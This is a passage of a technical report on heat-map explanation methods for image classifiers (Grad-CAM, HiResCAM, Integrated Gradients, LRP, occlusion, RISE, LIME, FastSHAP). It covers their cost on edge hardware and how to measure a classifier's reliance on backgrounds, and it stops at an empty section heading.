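| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| HiResCAM | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With no bias, the logit is 2.6, and 85% of it comes from the soil. HiResCAM reproduces this exactly. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by the average gradient of 0.5 and puts two thirds of its total on the leaf.

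The methods agree whenever average pooling directly follows the feature maps, as in TinyCNN and MobileNetV3. They can differ for earlier layers, for max pooling and for networks with a separate weight for each cell, which Ellis's classroom network appears to have. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reflects how the network computes the logit if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. They offer no such guarantee for networks with several layers at the end.

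Crowd workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of everyday photographs for 250 pairs of image and class. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight, while 53% said Grad-CAM focused more on the dog and 26% said HiResCAM did. Most other classes showed the same tendency, although both maps came from the same network. A tester who looks only at Grad-CAM may therefore underestimate how much such a network relies on the background. The opposite error can also occur. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

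### Gradients at the pixels

A backward pass can continue through the whole network to the image, giving one gradient for each colour value of each pixel. This takes one forward and one full backward pass. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. These maps have the same resolution as the photograph, so they could in principle pick out a thin line of text or a date stamp that a 7 × 7 grid would blur into its surroundings.

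Gradient maps are noisy. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) trace much of the noise to layers that shrink the feature maps, especially max pooling, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. An untrained network produced similar noise. When checking for compression traces, a regular grid in a gradient map can therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from JPEG blocks.

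Muzellec and colleagues filter out the fine patterns, choosing the filter's strength separately for each network and method to get the best results in deletion and insertion tests. On a ResNet50, filtering raised insertion area minus deletion area from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients. In one example, the best filter kept only patterns of up to ten cycles across the image. Such a map contains no detail finer than about a twentieth of the image's width, which is not much finer than a 14 × 14 grid.

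Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though x alone raised the output.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually black, and gradually turns it into the photograph x. With m steps, the contribution of pixel value i to the score f is

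IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1 to m

In the example above, five steps from 0 to 2 give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The contribution is therefore 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, but the true change in the score is 1. With 25 steps, the contribution is 0.96. The contributions should add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score, so testers can compare the two to check whether they used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of this difference.

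Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. On Muzellec and colleagues' hardware, the method took 42.7 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for plain gradients. Angelakis used 32 steps, and the method was still the slowest in his comparison.

A map whose contributions add up to the correct total may still not be useful. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the method gives them no contribution even if the model relies on them. This is a serious limitation for night photographs from wildlife cameras, where much of the background is black. A second map with a noise baseline would help reveal the problem.

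The theoretical case for Integrated Gradients has also needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties that any explanation should have, because they could not find an experiment that separates a faulty model from a faulty heat map. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the claim that it is the only method with those properties. They prove that the method is unique under other sets of conditions.

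### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the values in the layer before, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, a value aᵢ with weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ

If a neuron has a relevance of 2.0 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, those inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The calculation needs one forward pass and the equivalent of one backward pass. Like Integrated Gradients, the method can assign relevance where the ordinary gradient is zero.

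The main drawback of LRP is that different kinds of layers need different rules. Angelakis left LRP out of his comparison because he had no suitable rule for his network's quantized attention and some of its other layers. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different LRP maps. Engineers often rewrite a network before deployment, for instance by merging a normalization step into a convolution, and this may change an LRP map even though the scores stay the same.

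### Covering parts of the image

Gradient methods need a differentiable model, which a deployed model file often isn't. Angelakis, for example, computed gradient-based maps on the source network, not on its INT8 version. Occlusion, RISE and LIME only require submitting images and reading the scores, so they also work when the model's internals are inaccessible.

Occlusion covers one region of an image at a time and records how far the class score falls. If the score rises instead, the covered region had been lowering it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to test whether a classifier had located the object or was using its surroundings.

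RISE covers many regions at once. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it switches cells of a coarse grid off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly. It multiplies the photograph by many such masks M and runs the model f on each result. The value for pixel i is

RISEᵢ = average of f(x × M) × Mᵢ / average of Mᵢ

If masks contain only zeros and ones, this is the average score over all runs in which the pixel was visible.

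*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can be used with any classifier. LIME, too, tests altered copies of the input. For photographs, software usually divides the image into patches of similar colour and hides random selections of them. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score based on which patches are visible, and the linear model's coefficients form the heat map.

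The following invented scores for one class show how the three methods differ:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Leaf and background | 0.90 |
| Background only | 0.80 |
| Leaf only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Occlusion gives the leaf 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and the background 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. RISE averages the scores with each region visible, which gives 0.60 for the leaf and 0.85 for the background. The best linear fit gives coefficients of 0.15 and 0.65. All three methods rank the background above the leaf. However, RISE has no natural zero, because a region with no effect would still receive the average score of 0.525.

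Occlusion fails when either of two cues is enough for the prediction. If the score were 0.90 with the leaf, the background or both visible, covering only one would leave the score unchanged, so occlusion would assign both an importance of zero. RISE and LIME sometimes hide both at once, so they detect the resulting drop in score.

Occlusion needs 196 extra forward passes for a 14 × 14 grid, and halving the side length of the patches raises this to 784. RISE needs one pass per mask. Angelakis used 128 masks, but Muzellec and colleagues write that methods of this type typically need thousands of runs. With 4,000 masks, RISE would need about 20 times as many passes as occlusion on the 14 × 14 grid. At 6.3 images per second, the speed of Ellis's classroom board, occlusion would take 31 seconds and RISE more than ten minutes.

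RISE and LIME results also depend on which random masks the software draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Repeating the calculation with new masks shows how much of the map is due to chance. The choice of fill for the masked areas can also affect the result, as in the deletion test.

### Speed and test scores

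Muzellec and colleagues timed these methods on a ResNet50 with a data-centre GPU. The test score in the table is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

| Method | Passes per image | Test score | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 0.24 | 42.7 |
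| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.31 | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per patch | 0.20 | 368 |
| RISE | 1 forward per mask | 0.41 | 626 |

Grad-CAM should be faster than input gradients because its backward pass is shorter, so the difference in time probably comes from the software. RISE has the best score, but takes about 120 times as long as Grad-CAM. Part of its lead may come from the test, since *RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion along with the method. In Angelakis's comparison, RISE did worse than most methods. He used a different network and different images, and 128 masks may also have been too few to rank 196 patches.

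Occlusion took 70 times as long as Grad-CAM and scored lower, so more passes don't guarantee a better map. ResNets end in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM on their last feature maps needs only a forward pass.

### Replacing occlusion in a prostate cancer classifier

Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, looked for a faster alternative to occlusion for a network that detects prostate cancer in images of tissue. The network labels tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, and occlusion maps for one slide took 30 to 90 minutes. They compared occlusion with CAM, HiResCAM, an LRP variant that combines several rules, and GradCAM++, which gives extra weight to positive gradients. They timed each method on one slide of 1,499 tiles:

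| Method | Seconds per tile | Minutes per slide | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1,084 MB |
| GradCAM++ | 0.08 | 2.19 | 1,578 MB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 | 2.20 | 1,578 MB |
| LRP | 0.11 | 2.98 | 2,476 MB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 | 26.87 | 36,308 MB |

Occlusion probably used so much memory because the software processed many partly covered copies of the image at once. Processing them one at a time would need little more memory than ordinary classification.

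For the deletion test, Krebs and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of pixels in each map, using a procedure designed to stop the model from getting information from the shape of the removed area. Removing the pixels chosen by CAM, GradCAM++ and HiResCAM lowered the score much more than removing those chosen by occlusion, and LRP did worst. At the larger percentages, CAM and GradCAM++ did better than HiResCAM.

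They then measured how much of each map's total fell inside the cancerous areas that pathologists had outlined. GradCAM++ and HiResCAM did best, although CAM did equally well when only the strongest parts of the maps counted. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Draelos and Carin argue, a faithful map should fall outside the outline whenever the model relies on something outside it. Krebs and colleagues also gave higher scores to maps that agreed with the occlusion maps, and HiResCAM again scored high. They justified this with an earlier study in which occlusion had highlighted patterns that pathologists recognise, but occlusion had done poorly in their own deletion test.

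One pathologist examined the CAM and HiResCAM maps of all 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both showed patterns that indicate cancer, and CAM's negative regions also showed patterns of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns but produced many more false positives. Krebs and colleagues still chose HiResCAM. Their own implementation of it cut the time for all the slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The pathologist had co-written the earlier occlusion study, so his judgement is not fully independent.

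The network's pooling layer helps to explain the differences. It keeps only the largest value of each feature map, so all other cells have a gradient of zero. Applied to these maps, HiResCAM places each channel's whole contribution in its largest cell, and the contributions add up to the logit minus the bias. CAM also highlights cells that the pooling discarded. Those cells may contain similar tissue, which could explain why CAM covered more of each tile. It could also explain why CAM did well in the deletion test, because when the largest value is removed, the pooling layer uses the next largest. On a network with average pooling, CAM and HiResCAM would have produced identical maps, so CAM, which takes less computation, would have been enough.

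### Networks trained to predict heat maps

A learned explainer is a second network that takes a photograph and produces a heat map in one forward pass. FastSHAP, a well-known method for training one, trains it to estimate each region's Shapley value, which is the average effect of revealing that region over all orders in which the regions could appear. In the leaf example, revealing the leaf first raises the score by 0.20, and revealing it after the background raises it by 0.10, so its value is 0.15. The background's value is 0.65, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

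Calculating these values directly is impractical. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and that testing a single order takes 10,000 runs. FastSHAP instead hides random regions of the training images and adjusts the explainer to reduce

( f(masked image) − f(blank image) − sum of the heat map over the visible regions )²

With only the leaf visible, the correct values above leave an error of (0.30 − 0.10 − 0.15)² = 0.0025. The error isn't zero because the two regions interact. FastSHAP chooses the masks so that the Shapley values give the smallest average error.

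FastSHAP moves most of the computation to training. With 5,000 images, 32 masks per image and 100 rounds of training, the classifier has to run 16 million times, enough for about 82,000 occlusion maps on a 14 × 14 grid. Training the explainer itself takes further computation, and the device needs room for a second network. FastSHAP can also train a copy of the classifier to handle masked images. The heat maps then describe the copy, which may not rely on the same features as the deployed model.

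A more serious risk is that the explainer learns what a typical heat map looks like. If the classifier relied on the leaf in most training images, the explainer can achieve a low average error by always highlighting leaves. On an unusual photograph, where the classifier relies on the soil, the map may still show a neatly outlined leaf. The explainer receives the photograph but not the classifier's internal values, so it would also produce the same map after an engineer quantized or replaced the classifier. Testers therefore need to compare its maps with occlusion results on images from new sources, and repeat the comparison whenever the classifier changes.

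## Running explanations on edge hardware

A device with enough memory to classify a photograph may have too little to compute a gradient map for it. During a forward pass, the device can overwrite each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. A backward pass needs information about every layer, so the device must store or recompute it. Even when memory is sufficient, the software that runs the model often doesn't provide gradients.

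### Memory for a backward pass

MobileNetV2, a common network for phones, shows how large the difference is. Most of its blocks expand the feature maps to more channels, apply a 3 × 3 window to each channel and then reduce the number of channels again. For a 224-pixel image, the first expansion produces 96 maps of 112 × 112:

112 × 112 × 96 = 1,204,224 values, or 1.15 MiB at one byte each

The next layer reads these maps and writes 96 maps of 56 × 56, which take another 301,056 bytes. Both sets have to be in memory at once, and their total of 1.44 MiB is the peak for inference because no other layer needs as much. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, give a peak of 1.7 MB for an INT8 MobileNetV2, which matches the total if the device also keeps the 16 maps it expanded. Either way, the network doesn't fit in the 320 kB of SRAM on the microcontroller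 they use for comparison.

A straightforward backward pass stores the outputs of all 52 convolutions, about 6.68 million values. The table compares this with inference and with a method that uses less memory. The backward-pass figures exclude the working memory for the gradients.

| What the device keeps | Memory |
|---|---|
| Inference: input and output of the most demanding layer, one byte per value | 1.44 MiB |
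| Backward pass: all convolution outputs, one byte per value | 6.37 MiB |
| Backward pass: all convolution outputs, four bytes per value | 25.5 MiB |
| Backward pass: one bit for each value that enters an activation function | 0.73 MiB |

At one byte per value, the stored outputs take up 4.4 times as much memory as inference does at its peak. Some microcontroller boards have external memory that could hold them. Le and colleagues list several with 8 or 16 MB but warn that using external memory takes a lot of time and energy.

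The one-bit method works because a heat map doesn't need gradients for the weights. To pass a gradient back through a convolution, the device needs only the weights, which it already stores. MobileNetV2's activation function, ReLU6, limits values to the range 0 to 6. The gradient passes through unchanged inside that range and is zero outside it, so the device needs to store only one bit per value. It can discard these bits as it works backwards. If it could hold each gradient in one byte, its peak memory would be about 1.7 MiB, only slightly more than for inference. With two-byte gradients, the peak would be about 3.1 MiB.

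One bit is not enough for MobileNetV3, because the slope of its activation function varies with the input. A device can instead keep only the small output of each block and rerun the block when the backward pass reaches it. For MobileNetV2, these outputs take up 0.55 MiB, and rerunning the blocks adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

CAM avoids the problem on MobileNetV2, which ends in average pooling and one linear layer. An exact map needs only the last feature maps, which take 7 × 7 × 1,280 = 62,720 bytes at one byte per value.

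### What the software exposes

A deployed model needs a runtime, the program that executes it on the device. Le and colleagues describe different tools for each kind of hardware. NVIDIA's Jetson boards use TensorRT, while Google's Coral boards and Hailo's accelerators each have their own compiler. Microcontrollers use TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, STM32Cube.AI or research tools such as TinyEngine.

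These tools prepare a model for forward passes. They may merge neighbouring layers, so the feature maps between them are never stored in memory, and they reuse memory wherever they can. The prepared model normally contains no backward pass. An engineer can export the gradient calculation as part of the model, as TensorFlow Lite's on-device training does, but the device then has to support every operation in it. Dehghani and colleagues classify Grad-CAM as a method for a host computer and do not run it on their microcontroller.

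Quantization also complicates gradient-based heat maps, because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function whose gradient is zero on each step. Software therefore usually takes gradients from the floating-point network or treats the rounding as if it had a slope of one. In either case, the heat map doesn't exactly describe the integer model on the device.

The usual workaround is to declare the last feature maps as a second output before converting the model. The runtime then has to return them together with the logits. Dehghani and colleagues used this arrangement for all their maps. On an INT8 model, the program receives integers q and has to convert them back. If the whole layer shares one scale and zero-point, the map is

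CAM(i,j) = scale × ( Σₖ w(c,k) qₖ(i,j) − zero-point × Σₖ w(c,k) )

Leaving out the zero-point shifts every cell in the map by the same amount. Their ranking stays correct, but the map no longer adds up to the logit, and setting negative cells to zero would remove the wrong ones.

The linear layer can also go before the pooling. It then becomes a 1 × 1 convolution that produces one 7 × 7 map per class, and averaging each map gives the logit. These maps are the CAMs, apart from the bias added to each cell. With 38 classes, the second output shrinks from 62,720 values to 1,862. The layer needs 49 times as many multiplications, but that is still only 2.4 million of MobileNetV2's roughly 300 million. With 1,000 classes, the multiplications would add about a fifth to the total. The two versions are mathematically identical, but an INT8 model rounds at different points in each, so the engineer has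 to test its accuracy again.

### An FPGA design for gradient maps

*Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) describes a hardware design that computes pixel gradients with little extra memory. The design uses FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. The test network sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes with 88% accuracy.

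During the forward pass, the design records one bit for each value that enters a ReLU, showing whether the value was positive. For each 2 × 2 max-pooling window, it uses two bits to record the position of the largest value. During the backward pass, the gradient goes to that position and the other three receive zero.

The backward pass through a convolution is itself a convolution, with each window of weights rotated by 180 degrees and the input and output channels swapped. The design can therefore use the same multipliers and buffers for the forward and backward passes, changing only the order in which it reads the weights from external memory.

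Bhat and colleagues report that the recorded bits take 24.7 kilobits, against 3.4 megabits for storing the layer outputs, a 137-fold reduction. This overstates the saving because the larger figure matches 32-bit storage, while the design uses 16-bit numbers. The recorded total is also small because the network has only one ReLU, after a fully connected layer, so almost all the recorded bits are pooling positions. With a ReLU after each of the four convolutions, as is common, the total would be 123 kilobits, still about 14 times less than storing the outputs in 16 bits.

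| FPGA board | Forward pass | Forward and backward | Added time | Share of logic cells used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pynq-Z2 | 43.53 ms | 66.75 ms | 53% | 72%, rising to 99% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 24.56 ms | 39.96 ms | 63% | 67%, rising to 89% |
| ZCU104 | 15.32 ms | 26.37 ms | 72% | 29%, rising to 37% |

The times come from simulations of the finished circuit design, not from measurements on physical boards. Supporting the backward pass took only one more multiplier unit and one more memory block on each board, but it also took 26% to 38% more logic cells, partly to schedule the second pass. The smallest board was almost full.

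The design computes plain gradients and two variants that treat ReLU layers differently. According to *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023), these methods suffer from saturation, the flat gradients that Integrated Gradients avoids. The paper speeds up Integrated Gradients by up to 3.6 times, but demonstrates this on GPUs, not small boards.

Other researchers have reported large gains, but on hardware that a camera wouldn't contain. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran explanations on a TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. This was on average 39 times faster and 69 times more energy-efficient than existing acceleration techniques. Bhat and colleagues had judged an earlier version unsuitable for edge devices because it targeted server-class chips and trained a new model to imitate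 the original. *ApproXAI* (2025) notes that such research had not yet considered the Edge TPU, the low-power version in Coral boards.

### Results on small boards

Memory is a much smaller problem on a Jetson board. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) reports training vision transformers on a Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory, one image at a time. The largest had nearly 40 million parameters and needed at most about 650 MB. A gradient map for the same network should need less memory, because training also computes gradients for the weights.

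A microcontroller can run a backward pass too if the network is tiny and someone writes the code for it. The board in Ellis's classroom system can train its own network on about 90 images for 20 rounds in about nine minutes, or 0.3 seconds per image in each round, roughly twice the time it takes to classify an image. The live heat map doesn't use this training code, although the code could have provided the gradients.

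Adding an explanation can also change which board is faster. In *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues ran an emergency-vehicle detector with Grad-CAM on a Jetson Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L accelerator. The Hailo set-up is typically faster for detection alone, but the Jetson was faster with Grad-CAM. They explain that the Raspberry Pi set-up has to split the processing for Grad-CAM. The accelerator runs a compiled INT8 file, while the Jetson's GPU can also run PyTorch, which provides the gradients Grad-CAM needs.

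Ćojbašić and colleagues report only relative speeds and judge the heat maps by their appearance. If PyTorch supplied the gradients, the maps may describe the original floating-point network rather than the optimized versions that run fastest on the two boards.

### Caching and offloading

Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, propose moving explanations to nearby servers and reusing them. For images, the system uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The system then searches for an earlier picture with a similar list and the same prediction. If it finds one, it returns that picture's explanation. Otherwise, it computes a new explanation with a method such as Grad-CAM or LIME.

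Singh and Roy report that 72% of requests could reuse an explanation. With reuse, the average response took 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 on nearby servers without reuse, 95 in a remote data centre and 127 on the device.

The paper describes its tests as real-world deployments in factory inspection, driving and patient monitoring, but it names no site and doesn't state whether the devices were physical or simulated. At least the scaling test may have been a simulation, because it goes up to 1,000 devices while the largest deployment has 200 patients. The patient data were vital signs, not images.

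The reported on-device time is hard to believe for image models. Singh and Roy give 127 milliseconds for a LIME explanation, which they say takes more than 1,000 model runs. That leaves less than 0.13 milliseconds per run on hardware such as a Raspberry Pi 4B or a Jetson Nano. In Le and colleagues' collection of published timings, MobileNetV2 takes 12.1 milliseconds on a Jetson Nano and 0.4 milliseconds on a much faster Hailo accelerator.

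Reused explanations are a poor way to look for shortcuts, because the heat map was made for a different photograph. A photograph of a cow on a beach may be similar enough to one of a cow in a pasture that the system returns the pasture photograph's map. A strongly compressed copy of a photograph would probably match the original, so the system could return the original's map and hide any effect of the compression. The system can test a reused explanation by running the model on 15 altered copies of the new input, but its search procedure does this only if the model has changed since the explanation was made.

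Sending images to a server also gives up privacy, one of the main reasons for processing them on the device. Singh and Roy note that stored explanations may reveal sensitive information and recommend encryption where privacy is critical. Encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a server has to decrypt an image before computing its heat map. Sending only CLIP's list of numbers for each image would reveal less, but the device would have to run CLIP, which is far larger than the models discussed here. A device that computes its own heat maps can send a few summary numbers instead of the photographs.

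### Three places to run the check

Engineers can check a model on a server before release, occasionally on the device, or on the device for every image. On a server, they have labelled test images and enough time for slow explanation methods. Edge Impulse's *AI Explainability with Grad-CAM* describes a commercial tool that exports the test images, downloads the trained model and draws Grad-CAM maps. In one example, the model misclassifies cats and dogs, and the maps highlight the surroundings. The article warns that such datasets often show cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

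The check should use the exact file that will run on the device. *XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) evaluates explanation methods on the full-size network, then prunes and quantizes it for phones. An evaluation before compression can't show whether the smaller network relies on the same regions. Occlusion works directly on the final file. For CAM, the engineer has to add a second output, then confirm that the changed file gives the same logits as the released one.

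A thorough check before release is practical even on the target hardware. Covering each patch of a 14 × 14 grid for 1,000 test images takes 197,000 forward passes. At Le and colleagues' speeds for MobileNetV2, this would take about 40 minutes on a Jetson Nano and less than nine minutes on a Coral Dev Board.

Checks in the field use time and energy that the device also needs for its normal work. Suppose a Jetson Nano classifies one photograph per second with MobileNetV2, using 12.1 milliseconds and 7 watts, and sleeps in between. *Filling the Pareto-Optimal Front for Affordance Segmentation on Embedded Devices* (2026) reports the power figure for other networks on the same board. Each classification then takes 0.085 joules, which adds up to 7.3 kilojoules per day. An occlusion map takes another 196 passes, which adds 2.4 seconds and 16.6 joules.

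| Check | Photographs checked per day | Added energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| CAM on every photograph | 86,400 | close to zero |
| Pixel gradients on every photograph | 86,400 | 3.9 to 5.3 kJ |
| Occlusion on one photograph in 10,000 | about 9 | 0.14 kJ |
| Occlusion on one photograph in 1,000 | about 86 | 1.4 kJ |
| Occlusion on every photograph | 86,400 | 1,434 kJ |

The row for pixel gradients assumes the same relative overhead as in the FPGA simulations. Occlusion cannot run on every photograph here because each map takes longer than the one second between photographs. Running it on one photograph in 1,000 adds 20% to the energy used for classification, and running it on one in 10,000 adds 2%.

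These figures leave out the energy for sleeping and waking, which can matter more than the energy for the check. If the board drew 7 watts all day, it would use 605 kJ, more than 80 times the energy for classification. *Filling the Pareto-Optimal Front for Affordance Segmentation on Embedded Devices* estimates that a 5,000 mAh phone battery would last about 3.5 hours at that power.

A slower device can build the map gradually, between camera images. Ellis's board, for example, could keep one photograph in memory and classify one covered copy of it after each new camera image. The board would then process about 3.2 camera images per second instead of 6.3, and the map would be ready after about a minute.

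How often to check depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share p of photographs, the probability that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault that affects 5% of photographs, 59 checks give a 95% chance of including at least one affected photograph. In the example, checking one photograph in 1,000 reaches 59 checks in about 16 hours, and checking one in 10,000 takes about a week. The formula assumes independent photographs, but a fixed camera produces long runs of nearly identical ones, so it helps to spread the checks over different times of day and predicted classes.

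An explanation for every photograph is mainly useful when a person is watching, as in Ellis's classroom. CAMs take little compute, so a device that works alone can still average them for each class over a day and compare the result with the average from the check before release. If the average for "tiger" moves to a corner of the picture, someone should look at the camera. The comparison can't prove a fault, because the device has no correct labels or outline of the animal, and tigers may have started using another path.

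### Faults that appear only in the field

A check before release can miss anything absent from its test images, such as a new background, a scratch on the lens or a newly installed lamp nearby. Ellis's five training runs averaged 95.6% accuracy on validation images, and on live images they averaged 87% for empty scenes, 98% for cups and 83% for pens. The validation figure is imprecise because each run used only three validation images per class, but Ellis found that it overstated live accuracy across the runs.

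Detecting most of these faults requires photographs from the field, but the check can run elsewhere. If the owner allows some uploads, a server can apply slower methods to the same photographs. The device should then send the exact input values it gave the model rather than a new JPEG, which would add new compression traces and could hide the ones that influenced the prediction.

Some faults can only be found by testing on the device. A software update may change how the camera sharpens or resizes pictures, and an accelerator may handle an operation differently from the simulator on the server. Engineers can store a few test images and their expected logits on the device and run the images after every update. A mismatch shows that the processing has changed, and no photograph has to leave the device. The stored images bypass the camera, so testing it as well requires photographing a known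 scene again.

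## Measuring reliance on the background

Moving a camera to a new site mostly changes the background of its pictures, so engineers need to know before release how much a model depends on the background. Heat maps give a first estimate, and pasting objects onto other backgrounds can confirm it. Researchers developed both approaches on large photo collections, where they found classifiers with good test scores that relied on scenery and on marks in the corner of the picture.

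### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of the edges in different parts of an image. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. The 2019 preprint reports an average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

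Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the other classifier they sometimes highlighted a copyright tag in the photograph's lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and that neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL competition noticed the tags for many years.

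Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag, but did detect one when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they change only the suspected cue, by both removing and adding it. However, they cover only a few images, so they don't show how many of the classifier's correct answers depended on the tag.

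Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16 network trained on these photographs and computes a range of possible relevance values for each pixel. In the horse photograph it discusses, the tag has high relevance even at the low end of the range.

### Background swaps in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured background reliance across a whole test set. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The resulting set, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version of the test, the background came from a photograph of the same class, so a bird was pasted onto the background of another bird photograph. In a second version, the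 background came from a photograph of a random class.

Both versions contain rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a background that doesn't match the class.

| Network | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Difference due to class of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
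| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

MobileNetV3-Small lost 34.9 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it lost 21.3 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed all 34.9 points to the wrong background, more than twice its actual effect of 13.6 points.

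The two networks designed for small devices lost about twice as much accuracy from mismatched backgrounds as ResNet-50 did. Overall accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (77.2% and 77.6%). Three networks are too few to show whether small size is the cause.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks on backgrounds without objects. ResNet-50 identified the class 17.8% of the time and MobileNetV3-Small 15.7%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. MobileNetV3-Small was worse at recognising a class from its background, yet wrong backgrounds misled it more often. Accuracy on backgrounds alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a misleading background will cause errors.

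Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. A single insect background caused this error for up to 52% of objects that weren't insects. These worst-case figures would overstate the error rate on ordinary photographs.

Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly eliminated the difference, with 71.3% accuracy on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones. But accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some of this loss probably comes from training on pasted images, and some from ignoring useful information in the background.

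### A graded test from 2026

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the distance between object and background on a scale instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and mismatched. They used the final linear layers of ten networks, which store a list of weights for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over the networks after rescaling. Hens, for example, are close to other birds and far from holsters. The researchers then pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds at every distance, which produced 953,862 images.

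All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the 25 furthest classes than on the 25 closest, depending on the network. Six representative networks also recognised 13.3% of the original classes from the background alone, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

The trend doesn't hold for every background. Natural scenes usually lowered accuracy more when the object was unrelated to them, but some roads, rooms and other human surroundings had the opposite effect. A test with only one or two replacement backgrounds could therefore mislead.

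The test included no MobileNets. One of its smaller networks, DeiT-S, has more than 100 times as many parameters as the leaf classifier TinyCNN. The study shows that newer and larger networks still rely on backgrounds, but it can't replace a test of the model on the device.

### The inside share

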